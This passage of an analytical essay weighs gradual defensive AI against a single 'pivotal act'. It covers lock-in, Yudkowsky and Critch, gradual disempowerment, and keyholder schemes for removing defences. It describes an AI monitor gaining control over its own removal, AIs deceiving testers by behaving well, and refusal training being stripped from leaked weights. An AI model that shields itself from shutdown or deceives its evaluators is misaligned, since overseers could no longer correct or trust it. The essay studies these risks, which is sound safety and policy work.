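Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies Arthur's idea to people who use AI for their work. Users can check the AI's output carefully or accept it with little scrutiny, and Hila treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by skipping the checks whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had checked. The value of using AI, when *n* people already use it, is

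*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

*P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r*, a term from Arthur's model, is the gain from doing what others do. In Arthur's model, the quality of a technology does not fall as more people adopt it. In Hila's model it does, because undetected errors spread and people lose some of their ability to judge the results. Hila writes that quality can improve at low levels of use and decline after a threshold, but under the condition printed with the equation, quality falls at every level of use.

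Each new user therefore makes using AI more attractive to each person, as long as *r* is larger than the resulting loss of quality per unit of effort. Suppose quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.01 with each new user, the effort is 2, and *r* is 0.02. With 500 users, quality has halved to 5, but the value to each user has risen from 5 to 12.5. A person who refuses to join produces better work but is at a growing disadvantage.

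For defensive AI, the fact that people stop checking its output may matter more than the equation. In the example, the managers knew that the fault would do 3 units of harm. If the analysts accept whatever the monitor reports, they may never notice the fault, and then even a removal that costs 1 looks like a waste of money. The colonoscopy studies gave mixed evidence on whether AI use weakens people's unaided skill, but people can stop checking without losing any skill.

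Hila offers no data, so the model shows only that such a trap is possible. The trap is also not permanent. Hila expects that heavy delegation could become unstable once errors multiply, and describes two other outcomes. In one, a minority of users who keep checking prevent everyone from drifting into delegation. In the other, institutions change the incentives by requiring people to disclose their AI use and show where their results came from.

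### Rising cost and the loss of the power to decide

In all these models, somebody could still order the removal if the harm became large enough, but writers often call this kind of difficulty irreversible. For example, in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) define ratchet effects as "irreversibilities in the development of a technique in a society" and propose ways to overcome them. They mean that individuals can hardly give up digital technology alone when the society around them relies on it, because of the burden on each person and the need to coordinate.

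A change is irreversible when no one can order its reversal, or when such an order would have no effect. Camera footage that an agency has already shared is a limited case. A defensive system that controls the means of removing it would be a more serious one. Suppose a government lets an AI monitor screen officials' communications, then decide who may access government networks, and finally approve changes to the monitor itself. Each step might make sense as protection against intruders, but after the last one, officials would need the monitor's approval to switch it off.

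The risk that people lose the power to decide grows differently from the cost of reversal. If each new system had a 1% chance of removing that power, the chance of having lost it would be about 10% after ten systems and 63% after 100. Once it is lost, even a larger harm would not lead to a reversal, because the people who want to act can't. Standard interfaces don't help much either. The obvious protection is to keep the power to remove a system outside that system, by giving the administrators' keys and the final decision to people who do not depend on it.

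None of the sixteen removals compared earlier failed because decision-makers had lost the power to decide. Congress kept its power over Section 702 surveillance even while collection continued after the law expired. The closest thing to a warning that such power could be lost is the statistical link between states of emergency and a weakening of democracy.

The power to reverse a change may also remain only with people who won't use it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that rulers who keep a society as it is could change their minds but won't, which leaves everyone else in much the same position as if change were impossible. MacAskill therefore thinks the definition of lock-in should not depend on whether anyone could still undo it. He adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which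 lock-in happens when uncertainty about the long-run outcome for some feature of society falls sharply.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill also describes how people with temporary power might make it permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in office for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, and use those 20 years to secure 40 more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each period gives the leaders enough time to secure the next, they stay in power indefinitely, and the point of no return may come long before anyone has the means to rule forever.

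The leaders can keep power indefinitely only if their chance of losing it shrinks as the periods pass. If they had a 10% chance of losing it in every period, they would have only about a 35% chance of keeping it for ten periods and would almost certainly lose it eventually. If the chance started at 10% and halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

The earlier cases provide a rough test because their sponsors had to renew them. If a measure were becoming irreversible, its renewals should become longer or easier to obtain over time, and its opponents should have less chance of ending it.

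| Measure | How long each term lasted | Opponents' power to change it |
|---|---|---|
| British terrorism powers | Six months in 1974, then repeated renewals, then no expiry date from 2000 | Kept: Parliament dropped the power to exclude people and later cut the detention limit |
| Australian compulsory questioning | Three years, then ten; most recently 18 months | Kept: Parliament removed detention in 2020 |
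| Section 702 | About five years, five and six; then four months, two years and under two months | Grew, until the law lapsed |
| French AI cameras | 22 months, then about two years, then three more | Kept, though supporters have widened the trial |
| US emergency over Iran | One year every time | Unchanged: any president can end it |

Britain comes closest to an irreversible change, since Parliament made a six-month law permanent, but later changes to the law show that Parliament could still cut the powers back. The terms of Section 702 grew longer for a decade, then shrank as its opponents gained votes. The French trial fits the pattern so far, but over a very short period, and it will lapse unless its supporters win another vote by the end of 2030.

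The historical examples of entrenchment in MacAskill's essay don't reach escape velocity either. Mary I of England burned Protestants and required everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but her half-sister Elizabeth reversed the policy within a few years. Pol Pot told his party in 1978 to purify itself, and a Vietnamese invasion drove him from power in January 1979. The Catholic Church wiped out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France and elsewhere, by about 1350. Their destruction was permanent, but the Church lost much of Europe to the Protestants two centuries later.

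MacAskill suggests that the American founders might turn out to have succeeded, because the liberal values in their constitution have lasted for more than two centuries and could shape the institutions that follow advanced AI. Yet Americans have amended the constitution 27 times, and it took a civil war to end the slavery that the original text protected. The founders also included a procedure for changing the constitution, which suggests they were not trying to lock in a set of rules.

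These failures are weaker evidence than they look. MacAskill accepts that the past has been in constant flux, as rulers died, successors held different values, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans, but he argues that these causes could disappear. He thinks that AI able to do any intellectual work could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that copies of it stored in several places would protect it from destruction. History can show only that nobody succeeded without such tools. However, MacAskill's argument depends on technology that nobody has built and assumes that rulers could make it pursue the goals they intended.

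In this argument, defensive AI could provide the first ten years. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring new dangers, such as widely available biological weapons. He notes that widespread surveillance could reduce some of these dangers but also help those in power to stay there. Leaders could introduce surveillance for a good reason, without planning to entrench themselves, and later find that it also made them hard to replace.

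The same mechanism could also help a society keep its options open. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025), a later post, describes a scenario in which the leading country pauses frontier AI development for one month. Its leaders might then decide that they need another month, and then several more. Each extension would rest on better information than a long pause agreed in advance, and the country could end the pause whenever it had learned enough. But people who oppose a long pause could foresee the extensions, which gives them a reason to refuse the first month.

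## Gradual defence compared with a single decisive act

A country that adds defences one at a time may end up unable or unwilling to undo the result. Whether that is a good reason to reject gradual defence depends on the alternative. Some researchers think that only a single decisive act, called a pivotal act, could protect the world from a catastrophic AI, and hardly any of their reasons concern reversibility.

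### Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act

The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues for it in roughly four steps. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking.)

1. A sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they can't learn from their first serious mistake with a dangerous one. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try".
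2. Refusing to build such an AI only buys time. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so ever smaller groups become able to build it. He guesses that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too.
3. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't stop those other groups. A sponge is also very safe, he remarks, and it prevents nothing.
4. While only one or a few groups have a powerful AI, one of them must therefore use it for something big enough to stop everybody else.

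Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. He also argues that an AI too limited to be dangerous couldn't carry out a pivotal act, so the AI has to be both very powerful and aligned well enough to leave survivors. He would accept a system with a slightly less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the likely alternative is that everybody dies. Someone who believes that will not worry much about whether people can undo the act.

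His wiki page *Pivotal act* explains why he thinks small steps are not enough. He compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. The red aces are good and the black ones are catastrophic. Dealing 1% more slowly changes very little, because the dealer will still reach an ace.

Suppose that gradual defence holds the chance of a catastrophic AI at 2% a year. The world has about a 67% chance of avoiding one for 20 years, but only a 13% chance of avoiding one for a century. To do better, the defences have to keep improving, or something else has to end the danger. So even if each component of a gradual defence is easy to remove, people could replace parts of it but could not safely dismantle all of it while somebody could still build a catastrophic AI.

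A pivotal act need not destroy anything. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI works out how to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would do about 27 years of thinking in a day, which might be enough to solve alignment before anyone else built a dangerous system. This would leave other people's computers alone but would give those who controlled the simulation an enormous advantage.

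### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the first laboratory to build AGI should not destroy its competitors' hardware, even though he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody would eventually build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue.

His main objection is that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out, so the plan could be bad even if the act itself would be good. The laboratory has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies, and such people will work badly with outsiders and eventually with each other. Once they have a powerful tool, they will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them. Competitors will hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and take more risks to build such a tool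 first.

Critch also thinks the laboratory doesn't have to act alone. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He wants humanity to have some way to disable hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones who plan to build them.

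A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts mostly know all this but don't expect the United Nations, or anyone else with authority, to act in time. "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, the commenter wrote. The real disagreement seems to be over whether anyone with authority would act in time. Critch's second objection depends on governments listening to evidence, but his first doesn't, because a secret plan to attack competitors would frighten those competitors even if every government were useless.

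In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggested that many states and companies could bring about a similar change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One country might design the emitters while others install them on their own territory. He thinks this is safer partly because the change would happen piecemeal.

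Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that vague proposals only sound gentler. Other commenters pointed out that software able to recognise a rogue AI would be complicated enough to hack, and that a false alarm could set off a weapon in another country.

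These are good objections to the example but weaker ones to the idea of a shared process, which could begin with better software security and add the emitters later or not at all. However, Critch never says how people could dismantle the network. Piecemeal change is safer mainly if people can stop or alter it after seeing the first steps, so his argument relies on reversibility without defending it.

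Drexler relies on it more openly, because part of his case is that separate components are easy to test and replace. He also answers Yudkowsky's time limit by arguing that once separate AI services can do almost any job, an agent that rewrites itself becomes less useful even as it becomes easier to build. That should leave fewer people with a motive to build one, but the defences would still have to stop the few who tried.

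### The ratchet objection at full strength

One of the main advantages of gradual defence over a single decisive act is that it is easier to correct. If dependence grows as systems accumulate, gradual defence may lose this advantage by the time people can judge the programme as a whole.

Gradual defence would also have the fault that nobody has to ask whether they want the world it creates, as somebody must before a decisive act. In a gradual programme, a ministry approves a network monitor, an insurer starts to require it, and a neighbouring country's police ask for access to its alerts. Each of these small decisions is sensible, but together they create permanent machine surveillance of everyone with a computer. Nobody is ever asked whether to have that surveillance, and once it exists it is too late to vote on whether to create it.

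A broader version of this worry is that AI could push people out of power without any attack or takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Jedlička summarises and criticises in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). In this scenario, as AI systems become better than human experts, they replace people in work and economic decisions, produce much of the culture, and run an efficient state without working democratic controls. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change becomes effectively irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues expect a security apparatus strengthened by AI to suppress any revolt.

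Defensive AI differs from, say, AI accounting software because tools that find terrorists and rogue AI systems can also find people who are organising to change the government. A state that needs fewer analysts and guards also has fewer staff who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. If this happened, defensive AI would both make reversal harder and weaken the people most likely to demand it.

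Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios are too smooth, because every feedback in them makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s against threshing machines. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects people who lose work or freedom to AI to organise against those whose living depends on it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ. Fear of a coming AI might even redirect its development before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

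He is probably right that the future will not be smooth, but resistance does not always lead to reversal. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and the machines stayed. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, possibly permanently. His argument may be weakest for defensive AI, because people rarely revolt against monitoring they have never noticed. The groups he expects to defend AI because they make their living from it would also be a source of dependence.

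### How well the replies work

Supporters of gradual defence can point out that when systems are separate, ordinary faults will appear in one at a time, so people can deal with each while the rest keep working. This doesn't hold when ten products run on the same AI model, and it may not hold for the faults that matter most to Yudkowsky. He argues that many problems of very powerful AI, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its testers, will not appear in weaker systems at all. If so, watching small failures would teach people little about the large ones.

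A better reply is that systems can be partly rolled back, as the changes to Section 702 and to Australia's questioning powers show. If people can still amend a system in this way, its current state isn't final, so it matters less that nobody chose it. This doesn't address the objection that the function itself is wrong, because these changes left it running.

Shared control should also help people correct mistakes. If twenty countries run their own defences, a bad rule in one need not spread to the others, and its citizens can see how their neighbours manage without it. But a defence against catastrophic AI may be only as good as that of the least protected country. If nineteen countries monitor large AI projects and the twentieth doesn't, a dangerous project can move there. The more a defence needs every country to take part, the less freedom any of them has to leave, and the more it resembles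 a single decision imposed on them all.

The last reply is that a decisive act would be at least as hard to undo, and I think it is right. Suppose an AI destroyed every GPU. If the world could build new ones, the danger would return within a few years unless somebody kept watching the factories. Preventing that would take a permanent enforcement agency, under the same pressures that have kept other security agencies going. If the world could not build new ones, the act would be irreversible. On his wiki page, Yudkowsky does hope that an AI could block hostile superintelligences only temporarily, but then whoever controlled that AI would have to decide what came next.

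A pivotal act would be somebody's decision, but the people deciding might be a few dozen employees of one company, and the rest of the world would have no more say than it has in a gradual drift. A gradual programme at least gives legislators, courts and voters repeated chances to object, although the record of sunset clauses shows that they often fail to use them.

### Defences that should be hard to remove

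Making a defence easy to remove can be a disadvantage, because an intruder or an abusive government could remove it too. This is why security companies make their products resist tampering. The danger is greater for AI models. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

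One way to judge whether a measure should be hard to reverse is to ask whose power it limits. A ban on searching camera footage for faces limits the police, and a government that meant to abuse its position would want to remove it early, so making the ban hard to repeal protects people when they most need it. The face-search system adds to the government's power, so making it hard to remove protects whoever is in office. Some measures limit one group's power while adding to another's. An intrusion monitor on government networks keeps out foreign spies, but ministers could also use it to find out which officials were talking to reporters.

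The harm a faulty measure can do if it stays in place also matters. A lock that wrongly keeps a weapon from firing is dangerous mainly during an attack, while a pulse emitter that wrongly fires does damage at once. Constraints that stop an action are usually safer to entrench than systems that take one, unless the blocked action is defending a country under attack.

Designers can make a defence much harder for attackers to remove than for everyone else, because an attacker usually has to act quickly and in secret, while a legislature can take its time. One method is to require several keyholders to approve removal. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing or coercing any one keyholder's approval, and each keyholder has a 20% chance of blocking a justified removal through absence or bad judgement. If these chances are independent, different approval rules compare as follows.

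| Approvals required | Attacker succeeds | Justified removal fails |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the only keyholder | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 41% | Under 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is better than relying on one person, both for stopping attackers and for allowing removals that ought to happen. Requiring all five stops attackers almost completely, but it also blocks most warranted removals. The benefit depends on the keyholders being independent. If one minister appoints all five, an abusive government needs to control only the minister.

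The approvals also take time, and CrowdStrike's customers in July 2024 could not have waited a week for three signatures. An organisation could let staff immediately switch off a defence on a single machine or site, have it turn back on automatically after a day, and keep the slower procedure for removing it everywhere. An attacker could still exploit the quick switch, but would disable the defence at only one site for one day.

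International agreements sometimes use a similar default. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month despite Russian and Chinese objections. A country that wanted to protect Iran could not do so with a veto, because a veto could only block the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

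### Could a country promise not to use decisive power?

Any pivotal act would leave one group with an AI that could overpower everyone else. Even if people could repair all the physical damage, they would still have to rely on that group to give up its power or use it well. Patell and Guest study the closely related problem of whether the United States, if it were about to gain such an advantage, could convince its rivals that it would not use it to threaten their survival. If it couldn't, a rival might start a war to stop the United States, even at the risk of nuclear escalation.

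They adapt a model from the study of international conflict. Let *V* be what an aggressive government would gain by using its advantage, and *m* what it would lose by breaking a public promise. It gets

*V* − *m* if it breaks the promise, and 0 if it keeps it

so the promise restrains it only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 30, breaking the promise is still worth 70. Powerful AI probably makes this worse, because it raises *V* and makes a country care less about other countries' disapproval. The government may also change its mind, or voters may change the government, after the promise has done its work.

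Spending money to show good faith doesn't help either. If the government pays *m* whatever it does later, it gets *V* − *m* from attacking and −*m* from holding back. Attacking is still better by *V*, so an aggressive government would be willing to pay *m*, wait until it was strong enough, and attack.

Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make an attack difficult or damaging to the attacker. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It might also build what Drexler in 1987 called active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to verify the shields, be confident that no unrestricted weapons existed elsewhere, and trust that nobody could fool the sensors. A limit on where a weapon works would be easier to check, because the weapon would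 need to detect only its own location.

The most complete guarantee would be AI that refused to help attack another country or build a successor without the same limit. Nobody knows how to build such AI reliably. Patell and Guest also warn that it would suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which many safety researchers want to preserve, and that the same method could lock in bad principles. This would be the most extreme case of a hard-to-remove defence, because no keyholders would be left to remove it.

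They are more hopeful that war can be avoided when rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain the advantage. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States overpowered it and 20 if it started a preventive war. It should start the war only if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 20%. If it sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain the advantage and a 60% chance that it would then use it, the chance of being overpowered is 30%. Measures that cut the 60% to 30% would lower the overall chance to 15% and make war a bad choice, even though they guarantee nothing. This assumes that the rival weighs the risks calmly, and no country has tested promises of restraint with this much at stake.

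The analysis supports Critch's point about fear. A government can make its promises in public, but a laboratory planning to disable its competitors would have to reveal the plan before it could reassure anybody about its limits. Countries that build up defences together can reassure each other more easily, as long as none gets so far ahead that *V* becomes very large.

### What the choice depends on

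If, as Yudkowsky assumes, the first dangerous AI gives no usable warning, several groups will soon be able to build one, and governments will not act, then small defensive steps will fail however reversible they are. But a pivotal act would also require somebody to align a very powerful AI at the first attempt, which Yudkowsky considers extremely unlikely on the present course. His argument therefore gives more reason to think the situation would be desperate than to think a pivotal act would fix it.

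The ratchet objection defeats the claim that gradual defence is safe because each step is reversible. It doesn't make a decisive act look better, since the act is no easier to undo. Whether gradual defence is still the safer choice depends on how many of its mistakes people would correct. Suppose that a pivotal act has a 30% chance of permanent disaster. A gradual programme has ten stages, each with a 10% chance of a mistake that would be equally bad if nobody ever corrected it. If people correct a share *c* of such mistakes, the chance that the programme ends well is

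(1 − 0.1 × (1 − *c*))<sup>10</sup>

If people correct 90% of the mistakes, gradual defence has about a 10% chance of disaster. If they correct half, the chance is 40%, which is worse than the pivotal act. The two are equally risky when people correct about 65%. If there is also a 2% chance each year, for ten years, that somebody builds a catastrophic AI despite the defences, people would have to correct about 85% of the mistakes for gradual defence to match the pivotal act.

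These inputs are invented, and a 30% risk is much too low for a pivotal act if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes. If the risk were 80%, gradual defence would be safer even if people corrected none of the mistakes, with or without the yearly risk. The earlier cases can't be used to estimate *c* either, because nobody knows how many of those measures were mistakes. But someone who favours gradual defence because it is correctable is relying on *c* being high, and can raise it by choosing systems that people can test, replace and switch off.
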